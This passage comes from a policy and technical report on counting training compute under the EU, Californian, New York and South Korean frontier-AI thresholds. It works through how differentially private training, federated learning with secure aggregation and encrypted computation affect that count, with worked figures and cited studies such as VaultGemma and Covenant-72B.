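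These criteria would make a privacy deduction hard to justify. A developer can often predict the overhead of encryption from the algorithm's design, so early determination is possible. Verification is harder, because a cloud company's records of chip use do not identify which operations served privacy. Even the developer could only estimate the efficiency loss from differential privacy. In favor of a deduction, the department must also ensure that the definition reflects the scientific literature and covers models "at the frontier", and a model weakened by the noise added for privacy may not be at the frontier.

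Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, points out that California must still decide, among other things, which companies the rules should cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that include baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted them, the compute count could become less important, because some duties would presumably apply regardless of the size of the training run.

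### What happens above the number

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unlike the EU AI Act, provide no procedure for contesting the classification. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if noise has left it no more capable than one trained with half as many. To avoid the classification, the developer would have to show that the system is not a foundation model. That might work for a system trained only on encrypted medical scans to detect tumours, but not for a general chatbot.

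The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator adjust the thresholds by rule, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). However, raising them would help every developer, not only those who use privacy methods.

South Korea's additional criteria could achieve part of what a deduction would. According to ZwillGen, one criterion is whether the system represents state-of-the-art technology. A developer whose model passed 10^26 operations only because of differential privacy could argue that the model falls short of the state of the art, without anyone having to calculate how many operations the noise added. But the developer would depend on the ministry's judgement, which is harder to predict than the result of a numerical test.

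### A run that counts in California but not in South Korea

Suppose a company trains the 500-billion-parameter model described above with 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and does not recompute activations. It then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of hospital records. Without encryption, this would take very little compute:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

The hospitals insist that the company never see the records, so it fine-tunes on encrypted data. If encryption replaces each floating-point operation with 100,000 integer operations, a number chosen only for illustration, the fine-tuning now takes 3 × 10^25 operations.

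In California, the company must add the two stages together and count both kinds of operation, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. Under the South Korean wording, only the 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations count, so the model stays below the threshold and the country's safety obligations do not apply, however advanced the model is. The EU presumption would apply even without the encrypted stage, because the initial training alone took nine times the EU threshold.

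## Does compute spent on differentially private training count?

Nearly all compute spent on differentially private training appears to count under the EU guidelines, though this is an inference from their general wording. Differential privacy requires extra arithmetic, which ranges from almost nothing to two thirds of the ordinary total depending on the software, and a provider could reasonably argue for deducting most of it. The larger increase in compute comes from the additional tokens a developer needs to make up for the noise. Those tokens go through ordinary training passes, which no exclusion covers.

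### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an additional record. A randomised training process A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results:

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. Including one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

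With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without Anna's record has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a certain sentence with her phone number. If the developer includes her record, the chance can rise to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 1,000, the factor is so large that the formula offers no meaningful protection.

Developers have to decide whether a "record" is a short passage of text, a document or everything that one user has written. If it is a passage and Anna's number appears in fifty passages, the guarantee for Anna is much weaker than the guarantee for a single passage, which is what ε measures.

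### One step of private training

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes how the developer handles the gradient, the list of numbers that the backward pass produces to show how each parameter affects the error. One step works as follows:

1. Select a random batch of about B examples, each of them a sequence of text.
2. Run the forward and backward passes, and obtain a separate gradient g for each example.
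3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. The length ‖g‖, also called the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Clipping multiplies the gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), so a gradient of length 4C shrinks to a quarter of its size and a short one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a random number to each entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σC.
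6. Divide by B and use the result to update the parameters.

Clipping prevents any example from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size. The developer calculates σ from ε, δ, the number of updates and the share of the dataset in each batch.

Clipping and noise add little arithmetic. Clipping takes four operations per parameter and example, two to square the gradient entry and add it to the norm, and two to scale the entry and add it to the batch total. If the reference run uses sequences of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary passes take 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 operations per parameter and example, so clipping adds less than 0.1%, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Noise adds far less because the developer needs it only once per batch. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that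 6 × parameters × tokens remains a good estimate for private training.

Clipping and adding noise therefore take far less compute than the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP that the earlier legal example assumed for these steps. An overhead that large can come only from how the developer obtains the separate gradients.

### How the clipping method changes the count

In ordinary training, the backward pass sums the gradients of the examples as it goes, so the gradient of a single example is never needed. Storing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory, since one gradient for a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

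Some methods save memory by doing more arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called ghost clipping. In most layers, an example's gradient is the product of two tables, one holding the numbers that entered the layer and the other holding the sensitivity of the error to the numbers that left it. Ghost clipping calculates the gradient's length from these tables without forming the gradient. A second backward pass then weights each example by its clipping factor and produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

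*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts the operations used by several methods. Ghost clipping uses one forward pass and two full backward passes, for a total of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 operations per parameter and token. Opacus, a software library, uses 8 because it calculates and stores a separate gradient for each example in addition to calculating the ordinary gradient.

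Bu and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method, book-keeping. It keeps the error sensitivities from the first backward pass so that the computer need not calculate them again, and it skips the ordinary gradient, which private training does not use. This brings the count back to about 6. For the reference run, each operation per parameter and token amounts to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Method | Operations per parameter and token | Reference run |
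|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Book-keeping | About 6 for short sequences | Slightly above 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Opacus | 8 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ghost clipping | 10 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Bu and colleagues list another two-pass method, FastGradClip, at 8 operations, but the steps they give for it add up to 10.

The figure of about 6 depends on sequence length, because computing gradient lengths involves comparing every token in a sequence with every other. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, Bu and colleagues' formula gives an extra 0.4 operations per parameter and token at 1,024 tokens, and 1.6 at 4,096. If all layers in the reference run had this shape, the run would total 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the shorter length, just below the threshold, and 1.15 × 10^25 at the longer length, above it. A developer with enough memory can avoid these extra operations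 by forming the separate gradients one layer at a time.

Two-pass clipping was still current in 2026. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) aims to reduce the memory the method needs for long texts, and *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes the method as a way to avoid storing individual gradients.

Running time is a poor measure of these differences. On GPT-2, book-keeping took 1.03 times as many operations as ordinary training but ran at 0.83 times the speed. Multiplying the reference run's compute by 1.03 gives 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that instead multiplied chip-hours by its usual utilisation would get 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

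Newer software narrows the speed gap. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clips each layer's gradient separately and combines the steps into one operation on the chip. In a speed test with the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100 chips, it reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training. The test did not produce a finished private model of that size.

### Why noise calls for more training

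Differentially private training is less efficient because of the added noise. The amount of noise does not depend on how many gradients are summed, so dividing the sum by a larger batch size B leaves less noise in the average. Private training therefore works best with very large batches. In ordinary training, increasing the batch beyond a certain size brings little benefit because the additional examples are mostly redundant. A developer using private training has to process them anyway to reduce the noise.

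McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained without noise and at 18 noise levels, then used the results to estimate the prediction error for other combinations of model size, batch size, number of updates, dataset size and ε.

They found that private training works best with much smaller models and far more tokens. With 10^22 FLOP, the best private model has around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training recommends about 20.

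By this standard, the reference run would be a poor way to train a private model, since it uses only 150 tokens per parameter. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 12 billion parameters on 122 trillion tokens. Those figures are far beyond the sizes McKenna and colleagues tested, so they indicate only the direction in which a developer training privately would move, toward a smaller model and more tokens.

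More compute also stops helping at some point unless the developer has more data or accepts weaker privacy. With records from 10 million people and ε = 4, McKenna and colleagues put this point at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. With 100 million people, it rises to 4.4 × 10^22, and with a billion to about 10^23. The last figure hardly changes when ε increases, perhaps because the experiments did not include larger models. Even so, the pattern suggests that a company with a modest private dataset has little reason to use close to 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch with differential privacy.

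How much efficiency is lost also depends on the developer's skill. In one comparison, a well-chosen private configuration with 2 × 10^18 FLOP performed about as well as the best of three conventional ones with five times as much. Compared with a configuration close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, the compute saving was more than 100-fold. A provider that attributed all its additional compute to privacy might therefore be including compute wasted by a bad configuration.

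These results come from one type of model and one dataset, and McKenna and colleagues caution that the exact figures may differ for others. They also assumed that the ratio of noise to batch size largely determines the result, and their checks only partly confirmed this.

### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of these scaling laws to design VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it released openly in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start.

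The training data was the 13-trillion-token collection that Google had used for Gemma 2, an earlier family of ordinary models. The developers cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, a short length that saved compute and so allowed larger batches. They made 100,000 updates with an average of 517,989 sequences each. The architecture-based estimate is therefore:

- tokens: 100,000 × 517,989 × 1,024 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13
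- compute: 6 × 10^9 × 5.3 × 10^13 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The model processed 53 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the dataset contains. All of these tokens count under EU guidance. In its worked examples, the European Commission counts all 164 passes one model made through the same 61 billion tokens.

Clipping added little to this compute. Each of the 2,048 chips processed the separate gradients of four sequences at a time, and the developers combined 64 such rounds into each update, so a batch had room for 524,288 sequences. Batch sizes varied because the privacy guarantee relies on selecting sequences at random. The developers filled the empty places with padding, which made up less than 2% of each batch. A provider could list the padding as separable overhead, but it would rarely determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

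VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each 1,024-token sequence. The guarantee is weaker for a person or document that appears in many sequences, because it treats repeated copies of a sequence as separate records, and some documents could appear up to seven times. The developers tested for memorisation on about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens of each text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some text.

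Differentially private training made the model much weaker. The scores below are percentages on three standard tests: ARC-Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters, private | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
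| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably overstates the effect of private training, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

A later comparison puts VaultGemma somewhat higher. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports FactScores, the share of claims in a model's text that are factually supported. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, Gemma 3 52% and GPT-2 28%. On science topics, VaultGemma's 40% was just above GPT-2's 39%, while Gemma 3 reached 50%.

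VaultGemma's operation count is not unusual for its size. The Commission's guidelines list eight models with roughly one billion parameters, with estimates from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of them has only 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is even more tokens per parameter than VaultGemma. Developers often train small models for a long time because they are cheaper to run. The operation count therefore doesn't reflect the efficiency loss from private training, which leaves the model able to do little for a count of that size.

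VaultGemma seems to be the largest language model trained from scratch with differential privacy as of December 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first such model with a billion parameters, and the September study of factual errors still used it as the private model. Training it took about one-thirtieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so how the threshold would apply to differentially private training is still a hypothetical question.

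However, VaultGemma exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, so it meets the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. Deducting the compute used for clipping, noise and padding would not change this, because the estimate of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP already excludes it. The provider of such a model could argue that it is an exception because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. That might be difficult, since models with at least a billion parameters and broad training data also count as general-purpose under the Act's preamble.

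### Which parts could a provider deduct?

The compute spent on clipping and noise probably counts under the mechanism test. It could also count under the effect test if the noise helped a model generalise. But it is less than 0.1% of the total compute, so whether it counts will almost never matter.

The extra work in ghost clipping matters much more, and the argument for deducting it is better. Of its ten operations per parameter and token, two produce an ordinary gradient that the method never uses, and two recalculate error sensitivities deleted to save memory. This recalculation closely resembles the recomputation of activations, which the Commission excludes. Book-keeping carries out the same private training without these four operations, so they add nothing to the model.

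One objection is that the Commission's exclusion mentions only activations. Another is that the first backward pass supplies the clipping factors, without which the developer could not make the update. The second objection is not decisive, because the update also depends on recomputed activations, which are excluded anyway. A provider that used ghost clipping for the reference run could therefore make a reasonable case for reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25. It should say that it has left out the extra operations. If they count, the true total is 67% above the reported one, far outside the permitted 30% error.

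The same deduction would be riskier in California, where the law has no exclusion for recomputation. For a run ten times the size of the reference run, ghost clipping would raise the total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the state's threshold.

Efficiency loss is harder to deduct because it counts under all three tests. A developer processes the additional tokens to improve the model, and they do improve it, through parameter updates. The compute for these tokens would remain in the total even if the Commission excluded every operation that serves only privacy.

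A provider could still estimate the plaintext-equivalent compute, meaning what the same training would have needed without protection. It could do this without a second full-size run by training a series of small models with and without noise, fitting scaling laws to the results, and calculating how much ordinary training would reach the same prediction error. Sinha and colleagues used scaling laws to predict VaultGemma's final error to within 1%.

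Models with equal prediction error can still differ in ability. VaultGemma roughly equals GPT-2 on ARC-Easy, does better on TriviaQA and does worse on HellaSwag, so the amount of ordinary compute it corresponds to depends on the test. The guidelines also do not provide for converting private training compute into ordinary compute, so a provider above the threshold would have to contest the classification by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

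### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who want differential privacy can avoid the bulk of this extra compute by starting with a model trained in the ordinary way on public text and applying DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. The model has already learned the language and much else, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the advantage of starting from a pre-trained model by training GPT-2 to turn table entries into sentences, using a dataset of more than 40,000 restaurant descriptions. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches human-written examples on a scale from 0 to 100. Private fine-tuning with ε = 8 reached 63.2, compared with 69.5 for fine-tuning without privacy. The same model trained from scratch with the same privacy guarantee reached only 24.2. Larger pre-trained models also gave better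 results after private fine-tuning, whereas smaller models do better when trained privately from scratch.

The compute involved is usually tiny compared with the original training. Suppose the developer of the reference run fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of private messages and goes through them five times. With ghost clipping, this takes:

10 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^21 FLOP

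Fine-tuning raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.005 × 10^24 FLOP. All of the fine-tuning compute counts, but it matters only if the original model was already almost at the threshold. The noise added for differential privacy may require larger batches or more passes through the data, but even ten times as much fine-tuning would add only about 0.6% to the total.

Some private fine-tuning methods do not need per-example clipping. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes one for training on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The method protects those judgements, but not the text of the answers, by changing the formula that measures the model's error. This added negligible training time in tests with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

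Companies already use private fine-tuning on a larger scale than private training from scratch. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for differential privacy, the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning is more efficient, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original training text contained someone's address, the model may have memorised it before fine-tuning, and private fine-tuning does not remove it. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover all the training data has to use differential privacy from the start and accept a much larger efficiency loss.

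## How is compute counted when training is federated?

Under the EU guidelines, the provider of a federated model probably has to add up the training compute of every participant who contributed to it. The European Commission does not mention federated learning, but it has a rule on averaging model weights, the central step of the method. Few operations serve only privacy, so deducting them would barely change the total. Federated training can still raise the total, because a model may learn less from each token when participants train separately and combine their results only occasionally.

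### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats a short cycle. Its participants, known as clients, may be hospitals, companies or phones.

1. A server selects some of the available clients and sends them the current weights of the shared model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for many parameter updates.
3. The clients send back their new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old ones.
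4. The server averages what it receives into a new shared model and starts the next round.

*The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) describes a system in which clients can connect or disconnect at any time during training.

Clients with more data usually get more weight in the average. If client k trained on nₖ tokens in a round and ended with weights wₖ, and all clients together trained on n tokens, the new shared weights are:

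w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Suppose hospital A trains on three million tokens and ends with a certain parameter at 0.50, while hospital B trains on one million and ends with the same parameter at 0.90. The shared value becomes 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60.

The total compute is a sum over all rounds t and all clients k:

training compute ≈ Σₜ Σₖ (6 × parameters × tokens processed by client k in round t) + averaging

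If ten data holders share the reference run and each trains on 1.5 trillion tokens, each performs 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, but the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as if the run took place in a single data centre. Averaging takes about two operations per parameter and client in each round, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP over 1,000 rounds, which is less than a billionth of the run's compute. It needs so little compute that Google's researchers run it on ordinary processors without AI chips (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

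### The rule on averaged weights

When a provider creates a model by combining weights, for example by merging or averaging them, the European Commission's guidelines require it to count "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". The drafters may have been thinking of developers who average several finished models into one. Federated averaging combines partly trained models after every round, so the wording fits it too. Even without this provision, the clients' forward and backward passes would count, because they contribute directly to parameter updates.

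Taken literally, the paragraph could require a provider to count some work several times. In the second round, all ten clients start from the weights produced in the first, so a provider that added up the full training history of each client's weights would count the first round ten times. The sensible reading is that each operation counts once, as in the sum above.

The paragraph also covers weights that a developer takes from an existing model as a starting point. A different test applies when an outside organisation adapts someone else's model. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, the organisation becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A group of hospitals could therefore use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the reference-run model by federated learning before it would normally take on a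 provider's duties.

### Updates that the server never uses

Some of the clients' work never reaches the shared model. A phone may lose its connection, or a hospital's computer may finish too late. In Douillard and colleagues' system, the server waits for a minimum number of participants, allows a short grace period, and leaves the rest out of the average for that round.

The amount of unused work can be large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that at least 70 participants trained over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and earn rewards for contributing. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The organisers capped the number of updates per round at 20 and rejected some that seemed low-quality or copied from others.

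About 31% of the submitted updates therefore went unused. If the reference run lost work at the same rate, the clients would perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training, of which the server would use 9 × 10^24. The model would cross the EU threshold only if the unused work counted.

Whether an omitted update counts may depend on why the server left it out. If a client's connection failed, its update contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, so there is no reason to count it under the Commission's general rule. If the server compared 24 updates and kept the best 17, a regulator could argue that the other seven count, as discarded synthetic samples do, because selection requires the rejected candidates in both cases. Covenant-72B's organisers compared updates by measuring how much each one improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. The forward passes for this scoring would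 probably count too, since the results determined what went into the model and so were not purely diagnostic.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, including discarded branches of training. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum's more lenient approach because it could let developers keep much of their work out of the total. That concern is weaker when an update is lost in federated training because a phone's battery ran out, since nobody gains from the loss.

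In practice, the estimation method may again decide the matter, because an architecture-based estimate can leave out the tokens behind unused updates.

### Personalisation that stays with the client

After federated training, a hospital may adapt the shared model to its own patients and keep the result to itself. Fine-tuning the reference-run model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP. This fine-tuning does not improve the shared model, so the shared model's provider has good grounds for leaving its compute out of the count. The compute is also far below the one-third criterion, so the hospital would not normally become a provider.

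How to count compute is less clear when the provider itself personalises the model, for instance through an app on users' phones. The Commission treats later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. On the strictest reading, the provider would add the compute used on every phone to one total, although no copy of the model benefited from all of it. It seems more natural to count only the shared training and the personalisation of a single copy. Even on the strictest reading, the reference run would exceed the threshold only with more than 16,000 personalised copies at 6 × 10^19 FLOP each.

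Some systems personalise during training by keeping a few layers private to each client. Passes through these private layers should count towards training compute, because the client also uses them to calculate its update to the shared layers.

### Masking for secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal something about its data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a list of random numbers, called a mask, with one number for each parameter. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients' updates for one parameter are 5 and 3, and the mask for that parameter is 100, the server receives 105 and −97. Neither number is informative alone, but they add up to 8, the sum of the original updates.

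If the second client drops out after the two have agreed on a mask, the 100 stays in the sum, and the server needs the remaining clients' help to remove it.

*Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues, 2024) compares how the computation required by such techniques grows. For secure aggregation with K clients and d parameters, each client's work grows in proportion to K² + K × d, and the server's in proportion to K² × d. These expressions give growth rates rather than exact counts, but they allow a rough estimate. With ten clients, 100 billion parameters and 1,000 rounds, the client and server work totals about 2 × 10^16 units. Even if each unit stood for 100 operations, secure aggregation would take less than a millionth of the compute for the reference run. With 1,000 clients in every round, the same assumptions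 give 2 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.2% of the reference run's compute.

A provider would have a good argument for deducting the compute used for masking. Because the masks cancel, the server gets the same average as it would without them, apart from rounding, so masking is closely comparable to recomputing activations. Masking also generally uses whole-number arithmetic, which the EU definition excludes. But it takes so little compute that the deduction would hardly ever matter. Training directly on secret-shared data is a different technique and takes far more compute.

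### Efficiency loss from infrequent averaging

Sending the weights of a large model over the internet takes a long time, so each client updates its copy many times before the copies are averaged. The copies diverge between averages, and the averaged model can be worse than one trained on all the data together.

The most systematic measurements are of DiLoCo, a Google method in which several copies of a model, called replicas, train separately and combine their changes at intervals. Unlike plain federated averaging, DiLoCo uses momentum, so the server carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the next one. According to Douillard and colleagues, earlier work found that this produces much better models than plain averaging. The figures below may therefore understate the loss from plain federated averaging.

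*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. DiLoCo's replicas combined their changes after every 30 updates. The table gives the change in prediction error relative to ordinary training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
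|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Using more replicas made the result worse, but less so for larger models, and with two replicas the larger models did slightly better than under ordinary training. Averaging less often, down to once every 300 updates, also raised the error, though less for larger models.

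A small increase in error can correspond to a lot of compute, because error falls slowly as compute rises. With eight replicas, Charles and colleagues found that error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.102. They increased the number of tokens in step with the parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size, and error was proportional to compute to the power of −0.051. To make up for an error that is 1.1% higher, a developer would have to multiply compute by:

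1.011^(1 / 0.051) ≈ 1.24

For the reference run, this raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. With four replicas and the 0.3% loss measured at 10 billion parameters, the same method gives an increase of about 6%, to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The second estimate is based on a model closer in size to the one in the reference run, but the reference model is still ten times larger than any in the experiment, so both estimates are rough.

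Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same experiments to estimate that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. This is higher than 1.24 partly because the baseline is DiLoCo with one replica, which did slightly better than ordinary training. Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 participants and gets a factor of six. A federation of that size might then need 9 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 1.5 × 10^24 in a data centre. This figure is unreliable, however, because the experiments stopped at eight replicas.

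Other large runs suggest that the loss can be small. Douillard and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight separate groups of chips. The model averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, against 70.1% for a model trained the ordinary way, and the two models were also nearly equal on images. *Photon* (2024), from the company Flower Labs and the University of Cambridge, reports that federated models with up to seven billion parameters predicted text better than centrally trained ones.

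Covenant-72B is much larger. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the architecture-based formula. They compare it with LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in an ordinary data centre. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and K2 scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, K2 scored 82.9% and Covenant-72B scored 80.6%. The models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it makes a very large loss in performance unlikely.

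Federated learning for privacy is also difficult because clients hold different kinds of data. Copies of a model trained at a children's hospital and a cancer clinic would diverge, and their average might suit neither institution. Charles and colleagues split each batch evenly among the replicas, so all trained on the same mix of text. The participants in Covenant-72B likewise received portions of a common collection. These results therefore do not measure the loss from uneven data, and its size for a model like the reference run is unknown.

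A provider could not deduct the loss under the guidelines, however large it is, for the same reason it could not deduct the extra tokens that make up for noise in differentially private training.

### Who has to count?

When a consortium develops a model and places it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the provider may be the consortium itself. If ten hospitals commission a model and a university coordinates the work, the university would normally have to estimate the compute used by all ten, even if it owns none of the chips. The threshold applies to the shared model's total compute, however small each hospital's contribution.

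Casper and colleagues reach a similar result by treating organisations in a formal partnership as a single developer. They add that detailed standards will still need to address crowdsourced and federated projects, whose participants may have no such partnership.

Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total before the main training run begins and keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. A hardware-based estimate is difficult in federated training because the coordinator would need the type, running time and utilisation of every client's chips. On a phone, training may share the processor with other apps. Woisetschläger and colleagues, analysing the draft AI Act, note that it was similarly unsettled who should account for the energy that training uses on devices the provider does not own.

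The architecture-based estimate is much easier to make. The server has the model's parameter count, and it often needs each client's token count anyway to calculate the weighted average. In Douillard and colleagues' system, participants report their step and token counts to the server throughout training. A target for total tokens can also still be met if participation changes. When fewer participants than expected joined Covenant-72B, the organisers extended the training schedule to reach the planned number of tokens.

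These counts depend on honest reporting. Covenant-72B's organisers checked that participants had trained on their assigned text by testing whether each update improved predictions on that text more than on other text. Secure aggregation would make such a check harder because it hides individual updates from the server. Clients could still report their token counts separately, but the coordinator would have less evidence to verify them with. The guidelines' 30% margin would cover moderate errors in those reports.

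A project without a coordinator would be harder to fit into the rules. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe networks whose members would organise training among themselves, although no project had fully achieved this when they wrote. Under EU law, regulators would then have to identify a provider based on who placed the finished model on the market.

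### The same arithmetic without the privacy purpose

Developers also divide training among several places for reasons unrelated to privacy. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes computers without central control. Companies use distributed training because a single site may not have enough electricity, and OpenAI used it for GPT-4.5. Supporters of decentralised training want to build large models without depending on the biggest companies. Kryś and colleagues also see a possible privacy benefit, because the owners of conversations or car data might allow training on their data if it never left their control.

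All these approaches can use nearly the same algorithm. Charles and colleagues describe DiLoCo as a generalisation of federated averaging. In each case, participants run forward and backward passes on their own copies of the model and combine the results at intervals. It is impossible to tell from an operation count whether the data stayed in place because the law required it or because the developer wanted access to more chips.

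An exemption for federated compute could therefore cover the largest commercial training runs. Douillard and colleagues tested training on chips that are available only part of the time. They started with four groups of chips and at times added twelve more, which cut training time by 38% with the same total compute and similar test scores. If compute used in separate groups did not count, a company could train this way for purely commercial reasons and report almost nothing.

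Decentralised projects might soon benefit as well. The training run for Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, used about one-twentieth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used by such projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and that this pace could last another three to six years. If it does, one of them could pass the threshold in 2027.

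Legislators could limit an exemption to cases in which the coordinator has no access to the training data. They would then have to check contracts and access rights to verify who controls the data, because compute records don't show this. The exempted passes would also still make the model more capable. An exemption for secure aggregation alone would avoid both problems, because a company that trains on its own data has little reason to hide updates from itself. But it would exclude so few operations that it would rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold.

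## Do operations on encrypted or secret-shared data count?

Training on encrypted or secret-shared data can multiply the number of machine operations by thousands without making the model more capable. Most of the added work is arithmetic on whole numbers, while the EU threshold counts floating-point operations. The most defensible EU total is therefore the number of operations the encrypted steps stand for, roughly what the same training would need on unprotected data. This reading is an inference from general wording, and the two estimation methods in the European Commission's guidelines can give results that differ by a factor of thousands. The problem is hypothetical for now, because even the longest encrypted run among recent published examples took less than a thousandth of 10^25 operations.

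### One multiplication under homomorphic encryption

Most of the recent systems that run neural networks under homomorphic encryption use the CKKS scheme, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS works on integers, so the data owner first multiplies each real number by a scaling factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, the numbers 1.5 and 2.25 become 1,500 and 2,250.

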